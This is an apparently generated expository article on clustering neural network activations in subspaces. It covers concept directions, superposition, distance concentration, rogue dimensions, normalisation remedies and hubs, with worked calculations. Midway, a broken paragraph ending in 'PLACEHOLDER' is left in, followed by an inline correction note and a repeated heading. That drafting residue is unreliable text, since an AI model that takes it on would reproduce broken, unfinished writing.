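# Subspace clustering of neural network activations

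## Activations, concepts and what it means to cluster in a subspace

Subspace clustering searches for groups of data points that belong together in a few dimensions of a high-dimensional space. Researchers apply it to neural networks to find the concepts a network represents. Each data point is an activation, the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one token (a word or a piece of a word) or one image patch. This vector has 768 coordinates in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 2024. Most studies of language models take their activations from the residual stream, the running vector in a transformer that each layer reads from and adds to. Each token supplies one activation per layer, so data is plentiful. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) fitted each of their clustering models to 100 million activations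 from Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-2-2B.

A concept may occupy only a few dimensions of the activation space, in which case a distance computed over all of them consists mostly of differences unrelated to the concept.

### Concepts as directions and as subspaces

Most work in this area starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents features of its input as directions in activation space. A feature is a property such as "this text is in French". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write the activation as a sum

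h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

where each w is the direction of one feature and each f is the strength of that feature on the current input. Only this last step is linear. The network may need many layers of nonlinear computation to work out that a text is in French. A concept direction, then, is a line along which activations shift when the concept is present.

The word "direction" is used for several claims about a concept, and they need not all be true at once. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) distinguish three in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. The first is that the differences between paired words ("queen" minus "king", "woman" minus "man") are all parallel. The second is that a linear probe, which is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the coordinates, can predict the concept from the activation. The third is that adding a fixed vector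 to the activation changes the concept in the model's output without changing other concepts.

Some concepts need more than one dimension. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list several counterexamples to the hypothesis, including the days of the week and the months of the year, which lie on circles in GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B. A concept subspace is a low-dimensional linear or affine subspace within which the values of a concept vary (an affine subspace need not pass through the origin). The concept subspace of the weekdays has two dimensions because a circle spans a plane. Lee and colleagues conclude that nobody can settle the hypothesis in general, and that each claim has to name its model, layer, feature and dataset.

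A 4,096-dimensional space has at most 4,096 mutually orthogonal directions, and a language model presumably needs more features than that. In superposition, a model represents more features than the space has dimensions by using directions that are not orthogonal. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, then projecting the activation onto the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½. Setting the negative values to zero recovers all three feature values exactly. If all three features are active with equal strength, the vectors cancel, and the activation is the same as if none were active. Superposition therefore works best when features are rarely active together. Even then, a projection onto one concept direction includes a small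 contribution from every overlapping concept that is active on the same token.

### The tools

Euclidean distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between two vectors, with every coordinate counting equally. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, so it ignores their lengths. Neither measure is part of the network. Park and colleagues point out that a language model's predictions depend only on inner products between the final activation and the output vectors of the words. Multiplying all the word vectors by an invertible matrix and the activations by its inverse transpose leaves every prediction the same but can change the distances. The argument covers only the last layer, but it is a good reason to treat the choice of distance as the researcher's assumption.

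K-means is the standard method of full-space clustering, which groups points by their distances over all dimensions. It places k centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the orthogonal directions along which the whole dataset varies most, and keeping the first few gives one smaller space for all points. Neither method is guaranteed to find groups that a person would recognise. In *Clustering High-dimensional Data*, Plant, Bauer and Böhm (2026) ran k-means on photographs of traffic signs with about 3,000 pixels each, and the clusters scored 0.28 for agreement with the true classes, where 1 is perfect. Reducing the same images to two dimensions with PCA did not reveal the classes either.

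A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few of them. It does not group the activations. Shafran and colleagues object that a concept with several dimensions is split across many dictionary entries, with nothing in the dictionary to link them.

Activation patching tests whether a network uses what a researcher has found. The researcher replaces part of an activation with the same part taken from another input, and reads the change in the output. For a subspace, Lee and colleagues give the operation as

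Rᵀ[(I − P)Rb + PRs]

where b is the activation under study, s is the activation from the other input, R is a rotation that lines the subspace up with some of the coordinates, and P keeps those coordinates and sets the rest to zero. In words: rotate both, swap the chosen coordinates, rotate back. A probe cannot replace this test, because information may be present in an activation without any later layer making use of it.

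### A group that only a projection shows

Concepts can form clusters even in the whole space. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* gives the usual explanation (*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025))PLACEHOLDER

*(Correction: the broken paragraph just above, with its sub-heading, is a drafting error and should be deleted. The section continues here.)*

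### A group that only a projection shows

Some concepts form clusters even in the whole space. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual explanation that different cats activate many of the same features, such as furriness and pointed ears, so their activations land near one another. Such a group differs from other activations in many directions. This explanation does not apply to a concept that shifts activations along only one or two directions.

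In *Subspace Clustering for High Dimensional Data*, Parsons, Haque and Liu built a three-dimensional example on which k-means does poorly. It has 400 points in four clusters of 100, with dimensions a, b and c. The first two clusters are centred at 0.5 and −0.5 in dimension a, and both at 0.5 in dimension b, with a standard deviation of 0.2. In dimension c both are noise, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other two clusters were generated the same way in dimensions b and c, with a as the noise dimension.

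In the plane of a and b, the mean squared distance is 0.16 between two points in the first cluster and 1.16 between a point in the first and a point in the second, about seven times as much. Dimension c adds 2 to both figures, making them 2.16 and 3.16, and the ratio falls to about one and a half. With a hundred such noise dimensions, the two figures would differ by half a percent. The next section examines this loss of distance contrast.

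Dropping dimension c makes the first two clusters easy to see, but the other two then overlap. PCA does not help, because the noise has more variance than the clusters. Each pair of clusters needs its own plane, so subspace clustering differs from reducing the dimensions once and then clustering. Kriegel, Kröger and Zimek (2008) explain in *Detecting Clusters in Moderate-to-high Dimensional Data* that this also makes the problem circular, because one needs some of a cluster's members to find the right subspace and the subspace to find the members.

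### Two meanings of "few dimensions"

Rotating the whole example by an arbitrary angle changes no distances. The two planes that reveal the clusters still exist, but they are tilted, so looking at pairs of coordinates no longer shows the clusters cleanly. Saying that only a few dimensions carry a concept can therefore mean a few of the original coordinates, or a few directions that each mix all the coordinates.

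Which meaning applies depends partly on the layer. Elhage and colleagues say that a layer has a privileged basis when something in the architecture, such as an activation function acting on each coordinate separately, makes features tend to line up with coordinates. The inner layers of a transformer's MLP blocks have a privileged basis, and researchers call their coordinates neurons. Evidence from these neurons partly supports the first meaning. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reports that usually one to five neurons stand out for a feature, and that single neurons predict features better than random combinations do. But the top 50 neurons all score well, so the concept does not seem confined to five coordinates.

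The residual stream has no privileged basis in this sense, so the second meaning is the safer assumption there. Suppose a concept direction is spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates, each varying independently with standard deviation 1. A shift of length 4 along that direction is four standard deviations, which is easy to detect if the direction is known, but it moves each coordinate by only a sixteenth of a standard deviation.

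Mixed coordinates alone do not imply superposition. Shi and colleagues rotate two features on two neurons by 45 degrees. Both neurons then respond to both features, but the feature directions remain orthogonal, and reversing the rotation recovers both features exactly.

### Three lines of research under one name

Two of the three kinds of subspace clustering come from data mining. Axis-parallel subspace clustering searches for clusters within subsets of the original coordinates. These clusters can overlap, so a point may belong to different clusters in different subsets. Projected clustering assigns each point to one cluster (or to noise), and each cluster has its own set of relevant dimensions. Kriegel and colleagues distinguish the two terms this way but warn that the literature does not use them consistently. Both methods look for points that lie close together in the relevant coordinates.

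Linear subspace clustering, which comes from computer vision, groups points that lie on the same low-dimensional linear subspace, in any orientation, whether or not they are near each other. *Sparse Subspace Clustering* (Elhamifar and Vidal, 2012) gives as examples the tracks of points on a rigid object moving through a video, and pictures of one face under changing light. If the subspaces are the x-axis and the y-axis, then (5, 0) and (−5, 0) belong to the same group because both lie on the x-axis, even though they are much farther apart than (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1), which lie on different axes. Centroids don't help find these groups, because the points in a subspace need not gather around one.

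Neither tradition fits activations as it stands. Searching subsets of coordinates makes sense for neurons but much less for the residual stream. Linear subspace clustering can handle subspaces of any orientation, but it assumes a union of subspaces, with each activation in just one, while superposition implies that an activation is a sum of contributions from several. Plant and colleagues also report that methods that search for linear subspaces work comfortably only up to about 100 dimensions, and the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has forty times that. Some recent work combines the traditions. Shafran and colleagues, for example, start from k-means centres and then fit a separate low-dimensional subspace around each.

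### Why search without labels

For a known concept, a probe trained on examples with and without it is usually a better tool than clustering. The probe learns from the labels which dimensions to ignore, while a clustering method has to find them without labels.

The weakness of probing is that somebody has to name the right property first. Lee and colleagues describe a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99 percent at the fourth of seven layers. The network represented the board linearly, but relative to the player to move. Researchers who had tested only for black and white could have concluded that it had no linear representation of the board. Elhage and colleagues add that some features may have no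 name yet. For example, a network that predicts protein folding might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has described.

The case for unsupervised discovery is strong, I think, only if one also accepts its cost.

Parsons and colleagues note that a clustering algorithm returns some clustering for every dataset, meaningful or not. The same concern applies to sparse autoencoders. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Researchers therefore need to compare a recovered group with labels that were not used to find it, or run a patching experiment, before they call it a concept of the network.

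## When distances stop telling points apart, and when they do not

In the three-dimensional example of Parsons and colleagues, one noise dimension blurred the difference between two clusters. For any one concept, most dimensions of an activation may be this kind of noise.

Distance contrast is how much the distances from a point to the others differ, relative to their size. The usual formula is the farthest distance minus the nearest distance, divided by the nearest distance. A contrast of 3 means the farthest point is four times as far away as the nearest. In distance concentration, this contrast falls towards zero as the number of dimensions grows. Concentration does not by itself make distances useless for clustering.

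### Nearest and farthest neighbours

The standard result on concentration comes from Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*. Take a query point and n data points in m dimensions, and let D be the distance from the query to one of the data points. Beyer and colleagues consider the variance of Dᵖ after dividing it by its own mean, where p is any positive constant. Suppose that

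Var( Dᵖ / E[Dᵖ] ) → 0 as m → ∞.

Then, for every ε > 0, the probability that the farthest data point is at most 1 + ε times as far away as the nearest one tends to 1.

After the division, each distance has a mean of 1 and a variance that shrinks to zero, so it comes close to 1 with high probability. Because n stays fixed, the smallest and largest of the n distances also come close to 1, and so does their ratio.

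Apart from the variance condition, the theorem assumes only that the data points are independent draws from one distribution, that the query does not depend on them, and that the number of points stays the same as the dimensions increase. The coordinates need not be independent, and the distance function can be any non-negative function. Whether the theorem applies therefore depends mostly on whether the variance condition holds for the data. It holds for independent, identically distributed coordinates with finite moments. It also holds in an example where every coordinate is correlated with every other and each new one has a larger variance. It fails if all the coordinates are copies of the first, because the points then lie on a line, however many coordinates there are.

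The theorem gives no rate, so Beyer and colleagues ran simulations with a million uniformly distributed points. In one dimension the farthest point was on the order of ten million times as far from the query as the nearest. In 20 dimensions it was only four times as far.

### The case of independent coordinates

The rate is easy to derive when the coordinates are independent. Let x and y be two points with d coordinates each, all of them independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. In any one coordinate, the difference between x and y is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. The square of a normal variable with mean 0 and variance v has mean v and variance 2v², so the squared difference has mean 2 and variance 8. Adding up d independent coordinates gives

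mean of ‖x − y‖² = 2d

standard deviation of ‖x − y‖² = √(8d)

relative spread = √(8d) / 2d = √(2/d).

The mean grows in proportion to d and the standard deviation only in proportion to √d.

| Dimensions | Mean squared distance | Standard deviation | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4.9 | 82% |
| 20 | 40 | 12.6 | 32% |
| 768 (as in GPT-2 Small) | 1,536 | 78 | 5.1% |
| 4,096 (as in Llama-3.1-8B) | 8,192 | 181 | 2.2% |

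These figures are for squared distances. The distance itself is about 90.5 in 4,096 dimensions. Its standard deviation is about 1 for any large d, so extra dimensions move the points farther apart without making their distances more varied. Even among a million such points, the farthest from a typical query would be only about 10 percent farther away than the nearest.

The coordinates of real activations are not independent and do not all vary by the same amount, so the table is a reference case, not a prediction for these two models.

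### Changing the distance measure

Using a different distance may help. Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim studied Lₖ norms in *On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space* (2001). To compute an Lₖ distance, one raises the absolute difference in each coordinate to the power k, adds the results, and takes the k-th root. This is Euclidean distance when k = 2 and Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences, when k = 1.

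Aggarwal and colleagues show that, for independent coordinates, the gap between the farthest and nearest L_k distances scales as d^(1/k − 1/2), where d is the number of dimensions. The gap grows as √d for Manhattan distance (k = 1), stays roughly constant for Euclidean distance (k = 2), in line with the standard deviation of 1 found above, and shrinks toward zero for k of 3 or more. They therefore recommend small values of k, including fractions below 1.

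However, distances also grow as d^(1/k), so the contrast, which is the gap divided by the distance, falls as 1/√d for every k. The choice of norm changes the contrast only by a constant factor, which is √(1/(2k + 1)) for uniformly distributed coordinates. Manhattan distance therefore has √(5/3), or 1.29, times the contrast of Euclidean distance, the same gain as removing 40 percent of the dimensions. Letting k approach zero multiplies the Euclidean contrast by √5, the same gain as cutting the number of dimensions fivefold, so a space of 4,096 dimensions would have the Euclidean contrast of one with about 800.

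The paper's experiments look better than that. For six well-separated clusters in 20 dimensions, k-means put 99 percent of the points in the right cluster with k = 0.3 and 89 percent with Euclidean distance. But in the detailed Euclidean results, two centres shared one cluster while another covered most of two clusters. K-means often gets stuck this way when its starting centres are badly placed, so poor contrast may explain only part of the gap. The tests on real data are more convincing. In a set of radar measurements of the ionosphere, the nearest neighbours matched the query point's class 3,002 times with k = 0.5 and 2,430 times with Euclidean distance, where random choice would have given 1,884.

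A further problem for the residual stream is that rotating the space changes every Lₖ distance except the Euclidean one. The others make sense where individual coordinates have a meaning, as neurons may, but without a privileged basis the results depend on an arbitrary choice of axes.

Cosine similarity also concentrates. *Interpreting the Curse of Dimensionality from Distance Concentration and Manifold Effect* (Peng, Gui and Wu, 2024) extends the result to cosine distance for independent, uniformly distributed coordinates. For the normal coordinates used above, the cosine similarity of two random vectors has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. In 4,096 dimensions the standard deviation is 1/64, so almost all pairs are close to orthogonal.

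### A concept on one direction out of 4,096

To see how the concentration of distances can affect a concept, suppose that two equally large groups of activations, one with the concept and one without, lie in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The group means are 4 units apart along one direction and identical in all the others. Within each group, activations vary independently in every direction with a standard deviation of 1.

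A researcher who knows the direction can separate the groups with a threshold halfway between the means. Each mean is then 2 standard deviations from the threshold. A normal variable lies more than 2 standard deviations above its mean 2.3 percent of the time, so the threshold misclassifies 2.3 percent of the activations.

Now suppose the researcher has only the full-space distances. The mean squared distance between two activations in the same group is 2 × 4,096 = 8,192. Between groups, the separation adds 4² = 16, for a mean of 8,208. The standard deviation is √(8 × 4,096) = 181.0 within a group and 181.4 between groups, where the separation adds 8 × 16 = 128 to the variance. The two means differ by less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

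How often is an activation closer to a member of its own group than to a member of the other? Let x and y come from the same group and z from the other. Then y is the closer one whenever

‖x − z‖² − ‖x − y‖² > 0.

The left side has a mean of 16. Its variance is smaller than the sum of the two separate variances, because both distances involve x and tend to be large or small together. In a single noise coordinate the expression equals (y − z)(2x − y − z). These two factors are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variances 2 and 6, so their product has variance 12. Over all 4,096 dimensions, and with the extra 128 from the separation, the variance is 49,280 and the standard deviation is 222. The mean is 16/222 = 0.072 standard deviations above zero, and a normal variable with that mean and standard deviation is positive 52.9 percent of the time.

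An activation from the same group is closer than one from a different group about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This rises to 95 percent when distance is measured only along the relevant direction. It is 67 percent with 100 dimensions in total and 57 percent with 768.

The "noise" here is whatever varies independently of the concept, and in a language model much of it would come from other concepts. The calculation also covers only distances between individual points. Averaging over thousands of activations greatly reduces the noise, so a method that pools many samples can sometimes find groups that pairwise distances do not show.

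### Relevant and irrelevant dimensions

A large number of dimensions is not enough to cause this failure. Suppose the groups in the example differ along 30 directions, by 4 standard deviations in each, and the other 4,066 directions are noise as before. The mean difference in squared distance rises from 16 to 480, while its standard deviation rises only from 222 to 230. An activation from the same group is now closer than one from a different group 98 percent of the time, even though fewer than 1 percent of the directions distinguish the groups. With 10 such directions, it is closer 76 percent of the time.

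Contrast hardly improves. The typical distance is 90.5 within a group and 93.1 between groups, a difference of 3 percent. Although all the distances are nearly equal, those within a group are almost always smaller than those between groups.

Beyer and colleagues themselves made a similar exception for data that form well-separated clusters. If the query falls inside a cluster, that cluster's points are closer to it than the rest, so retrieving all of them is meaningful, though picking a single nearest neighbour among them is still close to arbitrary. If the query lies outside every cluster, choosing the nearest cluster is unreliable too.

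Houle, Kriegel and colleagues (2010), in *Can Shared-Neighbor Distances Defeat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, argue that many papers confuse low contrast between distances with the presence of irrelevant dimensions. They separated the two using synthetic datasets, most of which had 10,000 points in 100 clusters and between 10 and 640 dimensions. In a dimension relevant to a cluster, the cluster's points followed a normal distribution with its own mean and spread, while in an irrelevant dimension they took uniform random values. One series of datasets had only relevant dimensions, and another had 10 relevant dimensions regardless of the total. In a third, each dimension had an even chance of being relevant to any given cluster.

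In all of these series, contrast fell as the number of dimensions grew. To measure whether the distances were still informative, Houle and colleagues ranked all the points by distance from a query and computed the area under the ROC curve. This score is the probability that a random member of the query's cluster ranks ahead of a random point outside it, so the 53 percent above corresponds to a score of 0.53. When all dimensions were relevant, clusters became easier to separate as dimensions were added, despite the loss of contrast, but when only 10 of 640 were relevant, the clusters were barely separable.

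Low contrast between distances makes it hard to choose a suitable radius for clustering methods that look for all points within a fixed distance. Methods that take the k nearest points do not need a radius, only the ranking of points by distance.

Shared-neighbour similarity uses distances only to rank each point's neighbours and select the s nearest. The similarity of two points is the number of these neighbours they share, divided by s. If most of each point's s nearest neighbours come from its own cluster, points in the same cluster share many neighbours and points in different clusters share few. Houle and colleagues found that this measure often ranked points much better than the original distance, especially with s near the size of a cluster or somewhat larger. It also improved the separation of handwritten digits, but made little difference to photographs of objects, whose classes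 were already well separated.

Counting shared neighbours works only if the initial ranking is at least partly right. With 10 relevant dimensions out of 640, shared neighbours still scored below 0.6. In the example with one relevant direction out of 4,096, an activation's list would contain only slightly more members of its own group than of the other, so the overlap between two lists would barely indicate whether their activations belong to the same group. Houle and colleagues consider projection into subspaces more suitable for data with many dimensions and few relevant ones.

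### Ground truth and noise

In *The Curse Revisited*, Vandaele, Kang and colleagues (2022) generalise the calculation for pairs of points. They treat each observed point as a true position plus noise, and call distances informative if a point's neighbours in the noisy data are likely to be its neighbours in the noise-free data. This is a different question from whether the distances have contrast.

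Let x, y and z now stand for the true positions of three points in d dimensions. The noise has variance σ² and fourth moment μ₄ (the mean of its fourth power). After adding the noise, the probability that x is closer to y than to z approaches Φ(ζ) as d grows, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and

ζ = (‖x − z‖² − ‖x − y‖²) / √( 2d(μ₄ + 3σ⁴) + 8σ²(‖x − y‖² + ‖x − z‖² − ⟨x − y, x − z⟩) ).

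The numerator is the true difference between the two squared distances, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the noise in that difference. In the 4,096-dimension example, x and y are both the mean of one group, z is the mean of the other, and the squared distance between the two means is 16. Normal noise with σ = 1 has μ₄ = 3, so the formula gives 16/√(49,152 + 128) ≈ 0.072, as before.

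The theorem requires the noise to be independent and identically distributed across all points and coordinates, with a symmetric, continuous distribution and a finite fourth moment. It also requires the largest true difference in any single coordinate to grow more slowly than √d. This keeps any one coordinate from dominating the sum, so the proof can use the central limit theorem.

If the true differences in single coordinates stay below some fixed bound, the probability of the right order tends to one half when the signal grows more slowly than √d, and to 1 when it grows faster. The size of the noise does not affect either limit, although it affects the probability in any fixed number of dimensions.

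The threshold is √d rather than d because most of the noise cancels. Noise adds a shared amount proportional to d to both squared distances, and subtracting one distance from the other removes it. The only noise left is random fluctuation proportional to √d. Contrast, however, measures the signal relative to the whole distance, including the shared amount. If the signal grows faster than √d but more slowly than d, contrast vanishes while the neighbours become more reliable.

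Vandaele and colleagues confirmed this in simulations. They put x and y at the origin and set the i-th coordinate of z to i^(−1/α), so that a larger α makes later coordinates more informative. The squared distance to z then grows as d^(1 − 2/α), which is faster than the √d threshold when α is above 4. As d grew, contrast went to zero for every finite α they tried, from 2 to 6. Even so, y became more and more likely to be x's nearest neighbour for α of 5 and 6, while for α of 2 and 3 it became random whether y or z was nearer.

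They also tested whether reducing the dimensions first would help, as people often assume. They placed 25 points along a line, added noise, and asked six methods, including PCA, to recover the order of the points. Adding dimensions improved the results when α was above 4 and worsened them when it was below 4. The exception was a small autoencoder, which had trouble converging in high dimensions. PCA can therefore fail under the same conditions as the distances it is supposed to correct. Larger samples helped PCA, however. With α = 3, it reached a better result on 100 points than on 25, and it began to decline at a higher dimension.

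A trained model's activations have a fixed number of dimensions, so the formula for ζ is more useful here than the limits. The theorem's noise assumption is also doubtful, because variation from other concepts is neither equally strong in every direction nor independent across coordinates. Vandaele and colleagues say the conditions are hard to check in practice, because one may not know which features are irrelevant. If a concept is confined to a fixed number of dimensions, its signal does not grow with the model's width unless the groups also move farther apart. The limits indicate that, without such growth and with the noise the theorem assumes, the concept would end up on the random side of the threshold as models get wider.

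### Low intrinsic dimension

Distances can also keep their contrast when the data occupies fewer dimensions than the space has. Beyer and colleagues generated points on a two-dimensional plane inside spaces of up to 100 dimensions, and the contrast stayed about the same as for ordinary two-dimensional data. Ting, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel*, mention low intrinsic dimension as a possible reason why nearest-neighbour classifiers remain reasonably accurate on high-dimensional datasets.

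Between a plane and a space filled evenly in all directions there are many intermediate cases. Let the variances along d independent directions be λ₁, λ₂ and so on. Repeating the earlier derivation gives a relative spread of √(2/d′), where

d′ = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

acts as an effective number of dimensions. It equals d when all the variances are equal and is smaller otherwise. One of the examples in Beyer and colleagues has a variance of 1/i in the i-th coordinate. Contrast still vanishes in the limit, but very slowly. With 4,096 coordinates the effective number is only 48, and the relative spread of squared distances is 20 percent instead of 2.2.

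Higher contrast does not necessarily make a particular concept easier to find. Suppose two groups in this dataset differ along the 100th direction, again by 4 of that direction's standard deviations. A threshold on that direction still misclassifies only 2.3 percent of points. But the variance there is 1/100, so the separation adds only 0.16 to the mean squared distance between points in different groups. The difference between two squared distances has a standard deviation of about 4.4, nearly all of it from the first few directions. As a result, a point from the same group is closer than one from the other group about 52 percent of the time, slightly less often than in the example with equal variances. If the groups differed by 4 standard deviations along the first direction instead, the same-group point would be closer over 90 percent of the time.

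Before relying on nearest neighbours, Beyer and colleagues advise checking whether the distance to the nearest one differs clearly from the average distance. This dataset would do much better on that check than one with equal variances, but its distances would still be almost useless for telling points apart by the concept on the 100th direction. The check measures contrast along the directions with the most variance. In a real network, these may include a few coordinates with unusually large values that have little to do with the concept.

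## What full-space distances and clusters pick up in real networks

The calculations in the last section assumed that directions vary independently and mostly by the same amount. Real activations are very different. In some language models, a handful of the 768 coordinates largely determine the distances between activations, and in many embedding spaces a few points take up much of the other points' nearest-neighbour lists.

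### Rogue dimensions

A rogue dimension is a coordinate whose large values dominate cosine similarity or Euclidean distance. The term comes from *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021). Timkey and van Schijndel examined four transformers from 2018 and 2019, each with 12 layers and 768 dimensions. They ran 85,000 tokens of Wikipedia text through each model, drew 500,000 random pairs of tokens, and computed the cosine similarity of each pair at every layer.

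Cosine similarity is a sum with one term for each coordinate,

cos(u, v) = u₁v₁ / (‖u‖‖v‖) + u₂v₂ / (‖u‖‖v‖) + …

so it is possible to work out how much each coordinate contributes. The average over random pairs measures anisotropy, the tendency of all activations to point in similar directions. If activations had no preferred direction, the average would be zero.

A coordinate that contributes a lot to the average similarity may still explain little of the difference between pairs, because it could raise every similarity by about the same amount. To test this, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top coordinates, recomputed the similarities, and correlated them with the originals. The squared correlation, r², is the share of the variance in the original similarities that the remaining coordinates explain.

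| Model (last layer for transformers) | Average cosine similarity | Share from the largest coordinate | r² without the top coordinate | r² without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.89 | 76% | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| BERT | 0.37 | 69% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| RoBERTa | 0.75 | 66% | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| XLNet | 0.88 | 97% | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Word2Vec | 0.13 | 3% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| GloVe | 0.10 | 11% | 0.99 | 0.95 |

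In the last layer of XLNet, removing one coordinate out of 768 almost completely changes which pairs of tokens count as similar. That coordinate has a mean of 180, while the others average close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. If it were exactly 180 for every token, two vectors with nothing else in common would have a cosine similarity of about 0.99. No single coordinate dominates the vectors of Word2Vec and GloVe, older models that give each word one fixed vector.

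Some of the published figures should be read with care. The r² values for removing three coordinates and for removing five are identical in every layer of every transformer, which is hardly possible, so the last column of the table may show the results for removing five. The Euclidean distance results for RoBERTa and XLNet also match the cosine results digit for digit in every layer, so only the Euclidean results for GPT-2 and BERT are usable as evidence.

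In GPT-2, Euclidean distance is about as fragile as cosine similarity. From layer 3 to layer 10, removing the coordinate with the most variance leaves an r² of about 0.99, but removing three or five reduces it to 0.26 or less, and to 0.002 in layer 9. Several coordinates there have similarly large variance, so the others still dominate the distance after one is removed. BERT's Euclidean distances are much less fragile, with an r² above 0.9 in every layer except the tenth and eleventh. One likely reason is that a large value shared by all tokens cancels when one vector is subtracted from another, though it still affects the angle between them.

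Rogue dimensions are an exception to the earlier assumption that the residual stream has no privileged basis, because they are individual coordinates and often stay the same across layers. Timkey and van Schijndel cite other work that attributes much of the effect to layer normalisation, which rescales each coordinate by its own learned factor.

### What the rogue dimensions carry

Timkey and van Schijndel found that these coordinates affected the models' predictions far less than their effect on similarity would suggest, so distances overstated how much the models relied on them. They set each coordinate to zero in turn, in each of the last four layers, and measured how much the model's predicted probabilities changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity made almost no difference. The mismatch was smaller in BERT, and rogue dimensions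 often affected predictions somewhat more than an average coordinate did.

Park and colleagues argue that distance is the researcher's choice, not part of the network. This matters in practice because a coordinate can be very large and still have little influence on the output if the later weights make little use of it.

The rogue dimensions do carry some information, since their values depend strongly on whether a token is a full stop and whether it comes first in the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two tokens in first position have an average cosine similarity above 0.99, whatever the tokens are, compared with 0.62 and 0.56 for tokens elsewhere. Clustering the unmodified activations could easily produce a group of first tokens and a group of full stops. Both groups would be real, but a researcher would learn little from them about how the model represents meaning.

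### Centring, standardising and whitening

The usual remedies change the activations before any distance is computed. Centring subtracts the mean vector. Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so all coordinates have equal variance. A method called all-but-the-top subtracts the mean and then removes the first few principal components. Replacing each vector's values with their ranks limits how far any single coordinate can stand out.

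Timkey and van Schijndel tested these remedies against human ratings of word similarity for 4,577 word pairs from four datasets. They represented each word by averaging its activations over 200 to 500 sentences. Standardising worked best, improving agreement in almost every layer of every model apart from the early layers of BERT. Using ranks helped everywhere, but usually less. Centring failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions have exceptionally high variance as well as large means. All-but-the-top did poorly in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa and was sensitive to the number of components removed.

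After these corrections, the late layers agreed with human ratings about as well as the middle ones. The late layers had apparently kept much of the information about word meaning that earlier studies concluded they lose, but the distance measure had hidden it.

The benchmark favours properties that spread over many coordinates, as word meaning presumably does. For a single concept, the choice of remedy can matter a great deal. In the earlier example, two equally large groups have means a squared distance of 480 apart, and an activation from the same group is closer than one from the other group 98 percent of the time. Adding one coordinate unrelated to the concept, with a standard deviation of 30, lowers that to about 64 percent. The coordinate supplies only 18 percent of the average squared distance within a group but 99.5 percent of the variance in that distance, because its contribution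 to the variance grows with the fourth power of its standard deviation.

Centring does not change the clusters that k-means finds with Euclidean distance, because it moves every point by the same amount. Standardising solves the problem if the groups differ along many coordinates. The added coordinate shrinks to a standard deviation of 1, the rest barely change, and the figure returns to 98 percent.

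Whitening goes further than standardising. It rotates the data to its principal components and then divides each component by its standard deviation, so that the variance is equal in every direction and not just along the coordinates. This sounds like a more thorough version of the same remedy, but in this example it removes the concept from the distances almost entirely. The difference between the groups is itself a source of variance. If the means are δ apart, the total variance along the line between them is 1 + δ²/4, and whitening reduces the squared separation from δ² to

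δ² / (1 + δ²/4),

which is below 4 however large δ was. With δ² = 480 it is 3.97, and an activation from the same group is closer only 50.7 percent of the time. Rarer concepts lose less. For a group that makes up 1 percent of the data the limit is about 101 instead of 4, so a member of the group would be closer to another member than to an outside point up to 68 percent of the time.

All-but-the-top can also delete the concept along with the nuisance. In the same example, the added coordinate has a variance of 900 and the concept direction a variance of 121, so they are the first two principal components, and the method removes both if it removes two components. Standardising avoids this only because rogue dimensions align with individual coordinates and the concept here does not. If a single neuron carried the concept, standardising would shrink it just as whitening does.

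I would standardise before measuring distances in a transformer, and whiten only for a specific reason. The four models in the study are small and old, and the number and size of rogue dimensions differ even among them, so it makes sense to first compute each coordinate's mean and variance for any new model.

### Hubs

A hub is a point that is among the nearest neighbours of unusually many other points. If we list the k nearest neighbours of each point in a dataset, a point appears on k lists on average. In low dimensions most points appear on roughly k lists, but in high dimensions a few may appear on hundreds and many, called antihubs, on none.

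The case of independent normal coordinates shows where hubs come from. The squared distance between a query x and another point y is

‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2⟨x, y⟩.

For a given query, the first term is the same for all candidates. The second depends only on the candidate and has variance 2d, where d is the number of dimensions. The third depends on both and has variance of about 4d. About a third of the variance that determines how candidates rank therefore comes from the second term, which is the same for every query, so a point slightly nearer the centre of the data tends to be nearer to every query.

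In 4,096 dimensions, a point whose squared length is two standard deviations below average is closer than average to every query by 181 in squared distance. In the example with one relevant direction, belonging to the same group reduced the squared distance by only 16. Removing the shared part would help little in that example, since ranking by the third term alone raises the chance that a same-group activation is closer only from 52.9 to 53.5 percent. Hubs make neighbour lists worse, but irrelevant dimensions would still be a problem without them.

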